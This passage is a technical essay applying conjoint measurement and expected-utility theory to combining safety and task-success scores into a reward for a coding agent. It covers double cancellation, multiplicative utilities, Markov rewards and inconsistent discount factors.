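| s0 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 9 |
| s1 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 10 |
| s2 | 4 | 7 | 11 | 12 |

Dropping any one column leaves a three-by-three table that satisfies double cancellation. The full table fails because of four trade-offs, each of which compares one safety step with one task step:

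- (s1, t1) beats (s2, t0), so the step from t0 to t1 is larger than the step from s1 to s2.
- (s2, t2) beats (s1, t3), so the step from s1 to s2 is larger than the step from t2 to t3.
- (s0, t3) beats (s1, t2), so the step from t2 to t3 is larger than the step from s0 to s1.
- (s1, t0) beats (s0, t1), so the step from s0 to s1 is larger than the step from t0 to t1.

The outcomes themselves contain no cycle, but the sizes of the steps do.

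A general condition covers contradictions of every length. Take two lists of m outcomes, x₁, …, xₘ and y₁, …, yₘ. Suppose each safety level occurs as often in one list as in the other, and so does each task level. Then it must never happen that

xⱼ ≽ yⱼ for every j, with at least one of these preferences strict.

Under an additive scale, both lists have the same total, so the x's cannot all rank at least as high as the outcomes they are paired with if at least one ranks strictly higher. The condition for lists of two outcomes implies preferential independence, and the condition for lists of three implies transitivity and double cancellation. The four-column table violates the condition for lists of four.

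Fishburn's *Additive measurement* credits the condition to Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg (1959). According to Conder and Slinko, they were asking when judgements about which events are more probable fit a probability distribution, and later writers mostly used Scott's 1964 reformulation.

For a finite set of outcomes, an additive scale exists exactly when the designer can compare every pair of outcomes and her preferences satisfy the condition for lists of every length. Bouyssou and Pirlot stress that no single length is enough for all finite sets. For every m, some ranking on some finite set satisfies the condition for lists of m outcomes but violates it for lists of m + 1. For a table of a given size, though, checking lists up to some finite length is enough.

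### The same condition as a linear programme

The proof of the theorem points to a less tedious method than checking every pair of lists. The nine-outcome example has six unknown numbers, f(s0), f(s1), f(s2), g(t0), g(t1) and g(t2). Each strict preference is a linear inequality in these numbers, and each tie is a linear equation.

By Farkas's lemma, a result in linear algebra also known as the theorem of the alternative, either such a system has a solution or some combination of its inequalities and equations, with no negative multiples of the inequalities, adds up to the impossible statement 0 > 0. The coefficients here are all 0, 1 or −1, so whole-number multiples are enough, and multiplying a comparison by three amounts to listing it three times. The combination can add up to zero only if every level occurs equally often on the winning and losing sides, which is exactly a violation of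 the cancellation condition. So if the preferences contain no violation, the system has a solution.

Mallows and Vanderbei turn this into a linear programme, a kind of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly. Number the outcomes o₁ to o₉ from worst to best, write V(s, t) = f(s) + g(t), and

maximise ε subject to V(oₖ₊₁) − V(oₖ) ≥ ε for k = 1, …, 8,

with all six scores between 0 and 1. If the largest possible ε is positive, the solution is an additive scale. If it is zero, no additive scale exists.

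For the rank table, the first two trade-offs are each one rank apart and the third is two ranks apart, so adding them gives 0 ≥ 4ε and the maximum is zero. Now suppose the designer reconsiders one judgement and puts (s1, t0) above (s0, t1), swapping ranks 2 and 3. The scores

f = 0, 5/8, 1 and g = 0, 1/4, 3/4

then reproduce her whole ranking with at least 1/8 between neighbours. An additive scale can depend on a single close call.

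The method works with an incomplete ranking. Bouyssou and Pirlot describe collecting whatever comparisons a person is willing to make, turning them into inequalities, and testing whether the system has a solution. If it has none, the analyst can look for the scale that violates the fewest judgements or ask the person to reconsider some of them. Judgements are also noisy, so the analyst needs statistical tests to tell a real violation from a slip.

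Mallows and Vanderbei ran the programme on every strict ranking for several table sizes. The last column shows how many of the non-additive rankings violate double cancellation.

| Levels | Rankings with preferential independence | Additive | Failures that double cancellation detects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 42 | 36 (86%) | 6 of 6 |
| 3 × 4 | 462 | 295 (64%) | 159 of 167 |
| 3 × 5 | 6,006 | 2,583 (43%) | 3,233 of 3,423 |
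| 4 × 4 | 24,024 | 6,660 (28%) | 16,432 of 17,364 |
| 3 × 6 | 87,516 | 23,580 (27%) | 60,784 of 63,936 |

Double cancellation detects about 95% of the failures in each of the larger tables, so it is a good first check when running the full programme is inconvenient. A short list of forbidden patterns did not explain all the failures, and 40 of the three-by-six failures needed eight new patterns.

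Araujo, Black and colleagues (2023), in *Realizable Standard Young Tableaux*, prove that the share of rankings that are additive tends to zero as the table grows, if each attribute has at least three levels. They also conjecture that every strict non-additive ranking contains a contradiction in which no outcome appears more than once, as in the two failures above.

These percentages treat every ranking as equally likely, but a designer's preferences are not random. If she has thought in terms of exchange rates all along, her ranking will be additive however many levels each attribute has. The counts still show how much a designer assumes by using an additive reward. With four levels of each attribute, 17,364 rankings satisfy preferential independence but cannot be reproduced by any sum, so checking that condition alone does not rule them out.

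### What a small table leaves open

Even when an additive scale exists, a small table may say little about its spacing. Bouyssou and Pirlot give an example with three levels of one attribute and two of the other, which can serve as safety and a pass-or-fail task:

| | Failed | Complete |
|---|---|---|
| s0 | 1 | 3 |
| s1 | 2 | 5 |
| s2 | 4 | 6 |

The scores f(s0) = 0, f(s1) = 1, f(s2) = 3, g(failed) = 0.5 and g(complete) = 3 reproduce these ranks. If the other four scores stay fixed, any f(s1) strictly between 0.5 and 2.5, such as 2, also works. The ranking therefore doesn't determine whether a minor breach is closer in value to a serious violation or to a clean run.

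Ties would narrow this down, because each tie replaces an inequality with an equation. A table with m safety levels and n task levels has m + n unknown scores. An additive scale leaves three choices free, the unit and the two zeros, so fixing everything else takes m + n − 3 independent ties. This example needs two ties, and the nine-outcome table needs three. *Unique finite conjoint measurement* (1988) studies this question for finite sets in general. Outcomes rarely tie when the levels are coarse, but finely graded attributes can provide as many ties as the designer needs.

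### The theorem for finely graded attributes

Suppose an evaluator's preferences over pairs (s, t) meet these conditions:

1. They form a weak order.
2. They satisfy preferential independence.
3. They satisfy double cancellation, or just its version for ties, the Thomsen condition: if (a, y) ~ (b, x) and (b, z) ~ (c, y), then (a, z) ~ (c, x). Here ~ means "exactly as good as".
4. Solvability holds. If an outcome o is no better than (s, t) and no worse than (s′, t), then some safety level s″ makes (s″, t) exactly as good as o, and likewise for task levels.
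5. The Archimedean condition holds. A sequence of equal steps that stays between two fixed levels is finite.
6. Both attributes matter. At least two safety levels differ in value, and so do at least two task levels.

Then there are functions f and g such that, for all outcomes,

(s, t) ≽ (s′, t′) exactly when f(s) + g(t) ≥ f(s′) + g(t′).

If f* and g* also do this, there are numbers α > 0, β and γ with

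f*(s) = α f(s) + β and g*(t) = α g(t) + γ.

Every ranking with an additive scale satisfies the first, second, third and fifth conditions. Many small tables have an additive scale without satisfying solvability, but the proof needs solvability to find exact matches. The Thomsen condition is enough here because solvability creates so many ties that a condition about ties constrains the whole ranking. The rank table has no ties, so it satisfies the Thomsen condition trivially and still has no additive scale.

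Solvability requires an exact match only when the available levels include one that is too good and one that is too bad, so it can hold even if no task result would make up for some violations. Bouyssou and Pirlot describe a firm comparing a software investment with an investment in the cocaine market, where perhaps no profit could make up for the damage to its reputation. A designer may likewise hold that no test result would make up for leaked passwords.

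### Building the scale step by step

Narens (1974) notes that the proofs for finite and infinite sets use different techniques. Finite proofs solve inequalities, while infinite proofs build sequences, much as Hölder did for lengths. Here, a step on one attribute serves as the unit, as a standard rod does in measuring length.

Suppose the evaluator measures task success by the share of a large hidden test suite that the agent's code passes, and safety by how many megabytes of private data the run exposes. Both can vary almost continuously. She starts from a run that exposes 60 MB and passes 0% of the tests, and uses the improvement from 60 MB to 40 MB as her unit.

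She first asks what share of tests passed at 60 MB would be exactly as good as 0% at 40 MB. If her answer is 10%, the task step from 0% to 10% is worth one unit. She then asks what share at 60 MB would match 10% at 40 MB, and so on:

| Run at 40 MB | Equally good run at 60 MB | Task score g of the run at 60 MB |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 1 |
| 10% | 25% | 2 |
| 25% | 45% | 3 |
| 45% | 70% | 4 |
| 70% | 100% | 5 |

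These task levels form a standard sequence, in which each step is worth the same because each offsets the same change in safety. On this scale, the first 25% of the tests are worth as much as the last 55%, so a reward that used the percentage itself would misrepresent her preferences.

Next she reverses the procedure, using the task step from 0% to 10% to measure safety. A run at 40 MB that passes 10% might be exactly as good as one at 25 MB that passes nothing. Suppose repeating this comparison gives 12 MB and then 0 MB. The safety scores f for 60, 40, 25, 12 and 0 MB are then 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4.

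The two sequences form a grid of 30 outcomes, and she has compared only a few of them. If the scores are right, outcomes with the same total must be equally good. Take (25 MB, 10%) and (40 MB, 25%), which both total 3. None of her answers compares them, and neither transitivity nor preferential independence settles the matter. The Thomsen condition does. Her answers imply

(25 MB, 0%) ~ (60 MB, 25%) and (60 MB, 10%) ~ (40 MB, 0%),

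and the condition then gives (25 MB, 10%) ~ (40 MB, 25%). Repeating the argument covers the rest of the grid. A higher total also has to beat a lower one, and this follows from preferential independence, because 40 MB beats 60 MB whatever the test results.

The levels between the marks are scored last. A run that passes 33% of the tests scores between 2 and 3, and using smaller safety units narrows this range to a single number, as extra copies did for the rods. The Archimedean condition guarantees that a finite number of steps reaches every level. It fails if she values safety so much more than the task that no number of task steps adds up to one safety step.

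The theorem assumes exact answers, which people do not give. Bouyssou and Pirlot report that analysts seldom use standard sequences. The method requires the evaluator to judge when imaginary runs are exactly equal, and such judgements are less reliable than judgements of preference. An error can also shift every later mark on the task scale, because each question starts from the previous answer. If the evaluator says 12% when her true answer is 10%, her next question starts from 12%. Simpler methods, such as rating the levels directly, have a weaker theoretical foundation.

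### One unit, two zeros

The evaluator arbitrarily chose a starting level for each attribute, which set the zeros, and a safety step, which set the unit. Her preferences determined everything else. Another evaluator with the same preferences could choose different starting levels and a different step, but her scores would differ from the first evaluator's only by a constant added to f, another constant added to g, and one positive factor that multiplies both.

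The shared factor gives the safety and task scores a common unit, which two separate interval scales lack. If only the task score were multiplied by ten, the sum would no longer match the ranking, because 10% at 60 MB would no longer tie with 0% at 40 MB.

A safety difference can therefore be meaningfully compared with a task difference. In the example, cutting exposure from 60 MB to 25 MB is worth exactly as much as raising the pass rate from 45% to 100%, since each is worth two units. The ratio between a safety difference and a task difference also stays the same under every permitted change of scale. If f and g are replaced with their exponentials so that scores multiply instead of add, equal differences become equal ratios, but the two improvements still match because the match comes from the evaluator's preferences.

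Comparing a safety score with a task score is still meaningless. A run at 25 MB that passes 10% has f = 2 and g = 1, but this doesn't mean it is more safe than successful. Adding 5 to every task score would make g larger than f without changing any preference.

Bouyssou and Pirlot call it a common and critical mistake to ask people which attribute matters more and use the answer as a weight. In the example, the safety range from 60 MB to 0 MB covers four units and the task range covers five. If the designer rescales both scores to run from 0 to 1, she has to weight them 4/9 and 5/9 to preserve the ranking. If she then includes runs that expose up to 200 MB, the worst of which score −1 for safety, the safety range grows to five units and the weights become equal, even though her preferences among the earlier runs haven't changed. A weight such as 0.6 therefore has no meaning until the designer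 states the best and worst levels it applies to.

### Why a third attribute removes a condition

With cost as a third attribute, the additive form becomes f(s) + g(t) + h(u), where u is the cost of the run. Independence then has to hold for every subset of attributes, including the safety–task, safety–cost, and task–cost pairs.

A designer's preferences over two attributes can depend on the level of a third, even when her preference over each single attribute doesn't depend on the others. Suppose safety (s) and task success (t) are each 0 or 1, and she scores expensive runs by 2s + t and cheap runs by s + 2t + 10. She always prefers more safety, more task success and lower cost, whatever the other levels are. But she ranks (1, 0) above (0, 1) when runs are expensive and below it when they are cheap, so no sum of separate safety, task and cost scores can reproduce her preferences.

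If solvability and the Archimedean condition hold and at least three attributes matter, independence of every subset is enough. Bouyssou and Pirlot state the theorem without double cancellation or the Thomsen condition, because double cancellation now follows from the rest. The third attribute provides a place to store a difference and bring it back later. Suppose that at cost u

(a, y, u) ≽ (b, x, u) and (b, z, u) ≽ (c, y, u).

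Use solvability to find a cost v that exactly offsets the difference between safety levels a and b, so that (a, y, u) ~ (b, y, v). Then:

- (a, z, u) ~ (b, z, v), because the ranking of safety–cost pairs doesn't depend on the task level.
- (b, z, v) ≽ (c, y, v), because the ranking of safety–task pairs doesn't depend on cost.
- (c, y, v) ≽ (c, x, u). To see this, note that (b, y, v) ~ (a, y, u) ≽ (b, x, u), and that the ranking of task–cost pairs doesn't depend on safety.

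Transitivity links the three lines and gives (a, z, u) ≽ (c, x, u), which is the conclusion of double cancellation.

Suppose a designer holds the preferences in the rank table at some fixed cost, and that at some higher cost a minor breach is exactly as bad as a serious violation at the original cost. Then, for at least one pair of attributes, her ranking of their combinations must depend on the third attribute. For example, the cost increase she would accept for the same safety improvement might depend on whether the agent fixed the bug. The argument needs only one such matching cost, so it applies even when safety and task success have just three levels each.

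## Does the sum still work as a reward under chance and over time?

An additive scale ranks finished runs, but a designer chooses a policy without knowing how its runs will end. Training compares policies by their average reward, so the average of f + g has to rank gambles over runs the way the designer does. A scale can rank every finished run correctly and still rank these gambles incorrectly.

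Cut the coding agent's outcomes down to two levels of each attribute. Let f be 1 for a safe run and 0 for an unsafe one, and let g be 1 for success and 0 for failure. Compare the sum with u = 1 − exp(−(f + g)), which rises whenever the sum rises and so ranks the four outcomes the same way:

| Outcome | f + g | u |
|---|---|---|
| Safe, success | 2 | 0.865 |
| Safe, failure | 1 | 0.632 |
| Unsafe, success | 1 | 0.632 |
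| Unsafe, failure | 0 | 0 |

Policy A has an even chance of (safe, success) or (unsafe, failure). Policy B has an even chance of (safe, failure) or (unsafe, success). The sum f + g averages 1 under both policies, but u averages 0.432 under A and 0.632 under B. If the designer's choices among gambles follow u, she strictly prefers B, but training on f + g does not favor B over A.

### Utilities that can be averaged

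A lottery is a probability distribution over outcomes. Write pA + (1 − p)C for the lottery that gives A with probability p and C otherwise. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s when a person's preferences among lotteries amount to maximising an average. In the version that *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* uses, preferences among lotteries must be complete and transitive, like preferences among sure outcomes, and must satisfy two further conditions:

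- Lottery independence: for any C and any p strictly between 0 and 1, A ≽ B exactly when pA + (1 − p)C ≽ pB + (1 − p)C.
- Continuity: if A ≽ B ≽ C, then some p makes pA + (1 − p)C exactly as good as B.

Preferences meet all four conditions exactly when there is a function u on outcomes such that A ≽ B if and only if the average of u under A is at least its average under B. Any other function that does this has the form αu + β with α > 0.

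The proof builds u by first giving the best outcome a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. If a completed task with a minor breach is exactly as good as a 70% chance of the best outcome and a 30% chance of the worst, its utility is 0.7. Continuity guarantees that some such percentage exists for every outcome. By lottery independence, we can replace each outcome inside a lottery with its matching gamble. Every lottery then reduces to a gamble between the best and worst outcomes, where the chance of the best equals the original lottery's average of u. Comparing outcomes with gambles also fixes the spacing between levels, which a ranking of nine sure outcomes left partly open.

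Lottery independence is the most disputed condition. The argument for it is that if a coin gives C on heads and the designer's choice of A or B on tails, her choice matters only on tails, so the prize for heads should not affect it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern never listed the condition, but Malinvaud observed in 1952 that their formulation included it implicitly, because they mixed whole classes of equally good lotteries instead of single ones (Fishburn and Wakker, 1995). A safety preference that caps average harm can violate lottery independence, and one that gives safety strict priority can violate continuity.

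### When the utility is a sum

The theorem gives each pair (s, t) a utility u(s, t), which need not be a sum f(s) + g(t). Fishburn (1970), in *Utility Theory for Decision Making*, proved that u can be written as such a sum exactly when the designer is indifferent between any two even-chance lotteries that have the same probabilities for s and the same probabilities for t. Policies A and B are such a pair, since both are safe half the time and successful half the time.

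One direction is immediate. If u = f + g, its average is the average of f plus the average of g, and each depends only on the chances for its own attribute. For the other direction, pick reference levels s0 and t0. An even chance of (s, t) or (s0, t0) has the same separate chances as an even chance of (s, t0) or (s0, t). If the designer is always indifferent between them, then

u(s, t) + u(s0, t0) = u(s, t0) + u(s0, t).

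Set f(s) = u(s, t0) and g(t) = u(s0, t) − u(s0, t0), and the equation becomes u(s, t) = f(s) + g(t).

A designer who already accepts the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions can test an additive reward for the table of nine outcomes with four comparisons, one for each pair that includes neither reference level. Each comparison is harder to make than one between sure outcomes, because the designer must judge whether two gambles are exactly equal in value.

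An evaluator's answers about sure outcomes don't show whether the sum works as a reward under chance. The evaluator described earlier valued the steps from 10% to 25% and from 25% to 45% of tests passed equally. With finely graded attributes, her additive scale is unique up to a unit and two zeros, so any additive utility has to use the same spacing. For her to have such a utility, a sure 25% must be exactly as good as an even chance of 10% or 45%, at the same level of data exposure. If she prefers the sure 25%, her scale still ranks finished runs correctly but is wrong as a reward when outcomes are uncertain.

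Fishburn did not think people generally satisfy his condition. He compared two gambles on income over two years. The first gives an even chance of earning $5,000 in both years or $100,000 in both. The second guarantees $5,000 in one year and $100,000 in the other, with an even chance of either order. He suspected that many people would prefer the second because it guarantees one good year. He thought indifference between such gambles might be more reasonable when the attributes differ in kind, as safety and task success do. In an earlier paper, *Independence in Utility Theory with Whole Product Sets* (1965), he had noted that most procedures for rating people and products on several criteria rely on independence, often implicitly.

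The difference in kind between safety and success is weak support here. One designer may prefer policy B because every run achieves something. Another may prefer policy A because her company discards the work from any unsafe run, so B never gives her code she can ship, while A does half the time. Both designers treat safety and success as different kinds of thing, yet neither is indifferent between the policies.

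Even-chance lotteries are also enough only if every combination of levels can occur. Suppose that only six of the nine outcomes are possible:

| | t0 | t1 | t2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| s0 | possible | possible | – |
| s1 | – | possible | possible |
| s2 | possible | – | possible |

No two safety levels share two task levels, so the even-chance condition places no limit on u. But a sum still requires

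u(s0, t0) + u(s1, t1) + u(s2, t2) = u(s0, t1) + u(s1, t2) + u(s2, t0),

which only lotteries over three outcomes can test. Fishburn gives a six-outcome case of this kind as an exercise. It matters for a designer whose redescribed attributes rule out some combinations of levels, as harm and detail did.

### A weaker condition and the multiplicative form

A designer who fails Fishburn's test can often keep separate scores for safety and task success and add one more term. Keeney (1975), in *Multiattribute Utility Analysis*, a survey of methods for decisions with several objectives, calls safety utility independent of the task if her preferences among lotteries over safety levels, with the task level fixed, don't depend on what that task level is. If each attribute is utility independent of the other, the utility is either additive or multiplicative. With f, g and u all scaled from 0 to 1, both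 cases fit the formula

u = k₁f + k₂g + (1 − k₁ − k₂)fg.

Here k₁ is the utility of the best safety level with the worst task level, and k₂ is the utility of the reverse.

The formula follows from the uniqueness part of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. If her preferences among safety lotteries are the same at every task level, the utilities at one task level must be a positive multiple of those at another, plus a constant. So u is a straight-line function of f at each task level and, by the same argument, a straight-line function of g at each safety level. Any function with both properties is a constant plus multiples of f, g and fg. Setting the worst outcome to 0 and the best to 1 leaves k₁ and k₂ as the only free constants.

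If k₁ + k₂ = 1, the product term disappears and the utility is a sum. Otherwise its sign determines how the designer ranks policies A and B:

| Utility | k₁ | k₂ | Product term | Average under A | Average under B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − exp(−(f + g)), rescaled | 0.73 | 0.73 | −0.46 fg | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| Sum with equal weights | 0.5 | 0.5 | none | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Mostly a product | 0.2 | 0.1 | +0.7 fg | 0.50 | 0.15 |
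| Product alone | 0 | 0 | fg | 0.50 | 0 |

In the first row, safety and success partly substitute for each other, so having both is worth less than the sum of their separate gains. In the third, each is worth more when the other is present. The last row, the product, has the form of OpenAI's safe-completion reward. Because of its gate, it falls just outside Keeney's theorem, which requires k₁ and k₂ to be above zero. Of the four rows, the product favors policy A most strongly.

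The name "multiplicative" comes from another way of writing the formula. When k₁ + k₂ is not 1, let k = (1 − k₁ − k₂)/(k₁k₂). Then

1 + ku = (1 + kk₁f)(1 + kk₂g).

Both factors are positive under Keeney's conditions, so taking logarithms again gives an additive scale for sure outcomes, with a change of sign if k is negative. So even double cancellation and the linear programme cannot distinguish an additive utility from a multiplicative one.

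Under either form, the designer supplies one utility function for each attribute and the constants k₁ and k₂. Raiffa and Keeney (1975) cover how to obtain these in *Decision Analysis with Multiple Conflicting Objectives, Preferences and Value Tradeoffs*. The conditions stay manageable with more attributes because, according to *Multiplicative Utility Functions*, there are only as many conditions as attributes, and each concerns either a trade-off between two attributes or lotteries over a single attribute.

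Keeney applied the two-attribute theorem to the preferences of the nurse who ordered blood for Cambridge Hospital in Massachusetts, who had to balance running short against letting blood expire. He verified utility independence with her and obtained a function that seemed to represent her preferences reasonably well. He also describes a study of landing safety by Yntema and Klem, in which 20 US Air Force pilots judged situations that differed in cloud ceiling, visibility and remaining fuel. The utilities, fitted with a more general formula with eight constants, satisfactorily predicted the pilots' choices between 40 pairs of situations. But those choices involved no chance, so they provide little evidence of whether average utilities would have ranked lotteries correctly.

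In the multiplicative form, the value of raising the safety score f by one unit is k₁ + (1 − k₁ − k₂)g. If g is unbounded in both directions, this value is negative for some g, and the designer would then prefer less safety. *Generalized Utility Independence and Some Implications* states more generally that if a utility is unbounded above and below, either it is additive or some preferences reverse. A designer who adds a product term therefore has to bound her scores, so a fixed penalty for each leaked record, with no maximum, is safe only in a sum.

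### Averaging each score first

Evaluators often compute two averages for an agent, such as the share of runs without a violation and the share of tasks completed, and then combine them. *Decision Making Under Multidimensional Risk* (Ke and Zhang, 2026) distinguishes this from combining the attributes of each outcome first and then averaging. In its example, a policymaker who dislikes inequality faces an even chance of the incomes (0, 1) or (1, 0) for two people. If she scores each outcome before averaging, her score reflects the inequality that is certain to occur. If she averages each person's income first, both have an expected income of ½, so her score misses the inequality.

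Policies A and B both average ½ on f and ½ on g. Applying 1 − exp(−(f + g)) to these averages gives 0.632 for each policy, whereas scoring each run first gave 0.432 for A and 0.632 for B. The averages don't show whether the violations and failures happened in the same runs. If the designer's utility is additive, the two averages are enough, because a sum gives the same result whether the runs are averaged or scored first. Otherwise, the designer needs the joint frequencies of f and g.

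The two averages are also where reinforcement learning with several objectives usually starts. Each objective i has its own reward Rᵢ, and Jᵢ(π) is the average total of that reward under policy π, with later rewards discounted. A designer might rank policies by J₁ + J₂, by the worse of the two, or by how many of them reach a target. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, asked which of these rankings a single reward can reproduce if it depends only on the current state and action, with the same environment and discount factor. They proved that if any such reward works, a weighted sum does:

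R = w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + … + wₖRₖ.

Each policy visits every state–action pair with some discounted frequency. The average total of any Markov reward is the sum of the rewards weighted by those frequencies, so it is linear in them. If the designer ranks policies only by J₁ and J₂, two policies that tie on both must also tie on J, the single reward's average total. Since J is linear in the frequencies and stays constant whenever J₁ and J₂ do, it must be a weighted sum of J₁ and J₂, plus a constant.

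A weighted sum cannot always reproduce a ranking by the worse of the two scores. Suppose one policy averages 1 on safety and 0 on the task, and another averages 0 and 1. A half-and-half mixture averages ½ on each. Its worse score is ½, compared with 0 for each pure policy, so a designer who ranks by the worse score prefers the mixture to both. A weighted sum puts the mixture halfway between the two policies, so it can never rank the mixture above both. Skalse and Abate also rule out target-counting goals, goals that put one objective strictly first, and goals that maximise one objective subject to a limit on the other, except in degenerate cases where the rule makes no difference.

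This result is related to a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955 about combining several people's preferences. Suppose each person has a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility, the group has one too, and the group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every member is. Harsanyi proved that the group's utility must then be a weighted sum of the members' utilities, plus a constant. Here, safety and task success take the place of the people. Skalse and Abate had to extend the theorem because Harsanyi considered a finite set of outcomes and every lottery over them. An agent can have infinitely many possible trajectories, and its policies can produce only some of the lotteries over those trajectories.

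OpenAI's product can still serve as a reward, because a reward for a single response can be any function of that response, including safety times helpfulness. But the theorem covers rankings of policies by average safety and average helpfulness, and the product's average also depends on whether the safe responses are the helpful ones. Skalse and Abate also require the reward to rank all policies correctly, because training seldom finds the best one. Requiring it only to produce one chosen policy is much weaker, and a Markov reward can always do this if that policy is deterministic and depends only on the current state.

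### From one outcome to a whole history

So far each run has ended in a single outcome. An agent's reward usually arrives step by step, so the objects to rank are lotteries over histories. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem still applies, and it gives every finite history h a utility u(h). As *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* points out, a designer can always turn this into a reward by paying the agent, at each step, the change in utility that the step causes:

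reward for step t after history h = u(h followed by t) − u(h).

These per-step rewards add up to the utility of the whole run, apart from the constant utility of the empty history. But each one may depend on everything that came before it. Standard methods assume a Markov reward, which depends only on the current step, and preferences need a further property to be represented by such a reward.

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, call the property memorylessness. Take any past τ that ends in some state, and any two lotteries L and M over what happens from there. Write τ·L for τ followed by L. Memorylessness requires

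τ·L ≽ τ·M exactly when L ≽ M.

One might expect this to give the ordinary sum of rewards, but it gives something more general. Preferences meet the four earlier conditions and memorylessness exactly when their utility satisfies

u(t·τ) = r(t) + m(t)u(τ), with m(t) > 0,

where t is now the first step and τ the rest of the run. The proof uses uniqueness again. Since step t doesn't change how the designer ranks the futures that follow it, the utilities of those futures with t in front must be a positive multiple of their utilities without it, plus a constant. The constant is r(t) and the multiple is m(t).

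A multiplier can express how one event changes the value of later ones, which a plain sum cannot. Suppose a bug fix is worth 2, and a password leak is worth −3 and also halves the value of everything the agent does afterwards. A leak followed by a fix is then worth −3 + ½ × 2 = −2, while the sum would give −1. After a leak, the designer still prefers fixing the bug to not fixing it, so memorylessness holds. But the fix now adds only 1, and a reward that the agent simply adds up would overstate it as 2.

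To get rid of the multipliers, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh add a stronger condition called additivity, which makes every m(t) equal to 1. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* covers sums and discounted sums with one condition, temporal γ-indifference. For any step t and any lotteries A and B over histories, with γ short for γ(t), it requires

(1/(1 + γ))(t·A) + (γ/(1 + γ))B ~ (1/(1 + γ))(t·B) + (γ/(1 + γ))A.

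If we take the average utility of each side and rearrange, this becomes

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t)[u(A) − u(B)].

In other words, putting step t in front multiplies the difference between two futures by γ(t), which must lie between 0 and 1. When γ(t) = 1, both lotteries are even chances, and the condition has a plain reading. One of two futures will happen, one of them comes with an extra step in front, and the designer doesn't care which. The theorem is that the four earlier conditions and this one hold exactly when

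u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h), with u = 0 for the empty history.

The reward r is unique up to a positive factor. Adding a constant is no longer allowed, because it would change how long runs compare with short ones. Setting γ = 1 throughout corresponds to the additivity condition. Letting γ(t) take any positive value, including values above 1, corresponds to memorylessness.

Task success often satisfies a condition stronger than any of these: as in chess, only the final state matters, which here is the state of the repository. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh show that the utility of such a goal is the change in some score of the state between start and finish. They contrast it with sports such as gymnastics and diving, where how the athlete performs matters. Most safety rules likewise depend on how the agent acts. For example, an agent that copies out the passwords and then deletes its copy may leave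 the repository exactly as a safe agent would.

### One breach per episode

Suppose each shortcut adds 1 to the value of the task but requires the agent to edit a forbidden file. The designer doesn't penalize the first such edit in an episode but subtracts 3 for the second. A run with no shortcuts is worth 0, a run with one is worth 1, and a run with two is worth 2 − 3 = −1.

At the start, she prefers taking the shortcut by a margin of 1. After one breach, she prefers not taking it by a margin of 2. The past breach has reversed her ranking of what comes next, so memorylessness fails. Temporal γ-indifference also fails, since γ for the first breach would have to be −2. No reward for the current step alone can match these preferences, because a positive reward for the shortcut leads the agent to take it every time and a negative one leads it never to take it.

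This also violates Fishburn's condition, with the two steps as the attributes. Suppose one lottery gives an even chance of taking the shortcut at both steps or at neither, and a second gives an even chance of taking it only at the first step or only at the second. The chance of a breach at each step is ½ in both lotteries, but the first lottery averages −½ and the second averages 1. Fishburn's two-year income example has the same structure, and he considered the conditions that lead from lotteries over several periods to a discounted sum "doubtful in most situations".

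The designer can repair the reward by changing the state. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh suggest adding information about the past, and here one bit is enough. It records whether a breach has already occurred:

| Earlier breach in this episode? | Reward for taking the shortcut | Reward for not taking it |
|---|---|---|
| No | +1 | 0 |
| Yes | −2 | 0 |

Memorylessness now holds, because it only concerns comparisons between futures from a given state, and the bit separates states that the old description treated as one. The agent must also observe the bit. Otherwise it cannot tell a penalized breach from an unpenalized one, even though the reward depends on the difference.

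With the bit added, the best policy is to use the one unpenalized breach whenever it brings any gain. If the designer meant to forgive accidents rather than grant an allowance, her values were wrong, and the first breach should carry a penalty too. The larger state only lets her express her rule as a reward.

Language models avoid part of this difficulty. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) explains that training from human feedback adjusts a model on whole responses, not one word at a time. A grader that reads a complete transcript can count the breaches in it and give one score at the end. The problem returns if the designer scores each action separately to give the agent more frequent feedback, and the scorer sees only that action.

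The same limit applies when a designer is risk-averse about the total reward. Skalse and Abate give the example of preferring a reliable 5 units of reward to an even chance of 11 or nothing. They prove that replacing a run's total with a nonlinear increasing function of it, such as 1 − exp(−total), produces a goal that no Markov reward on the original states can express. The state must again include the total so far, which takes more than one bit to store.

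### Two discount factors

Discounting multiplies a reward n steps ahead by γⁿ. A designer may want to discount task success, since a fix is worth less next month than today, but see no reason to discount harm, since a leak next month is just as bad as one today. Suppose the task discount factor is 0.9, the safety discount factor is 1, and at step 10 the agent can gain 2 on the task by causing a harm of 1.

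| Judged from | Value of the gain | Value of the harm | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 0 | 2 × 0.9¹⁰ = 0.70 | 1 | Reject |
| Step 10 | 2 | 1 | Accept |

At step 0, the agent plans to refuse the trade at step 10. If it applies the same two discount factors afresh when it reaches step 10, it accepts. Judged from step 0, trades of this size are acceptable only through step 6, but each one looks acceptable when it arrives.

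Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, proves that no choice of fixed weights avoids this. He assumes that each objective satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions and that the combined preference does too. He also assumes that the combined preference is indifferent whenever every objective is, and that today's preferences about tomorrow's actions agree with tomorrow's. By Harsanyi's theorem, the combined value is w₁V₁ + w₂V₂, plus a constant. After one step, the part that concerns the future is

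w₁γ₁V₁′ + w₂γ₂V₂′,

where V₁′ and V₂′ are the values from the next state on. Tomorrow's preference uses the weights w₁ and w₂ again. The two agree for all futures only if γ₁ = γ₂.

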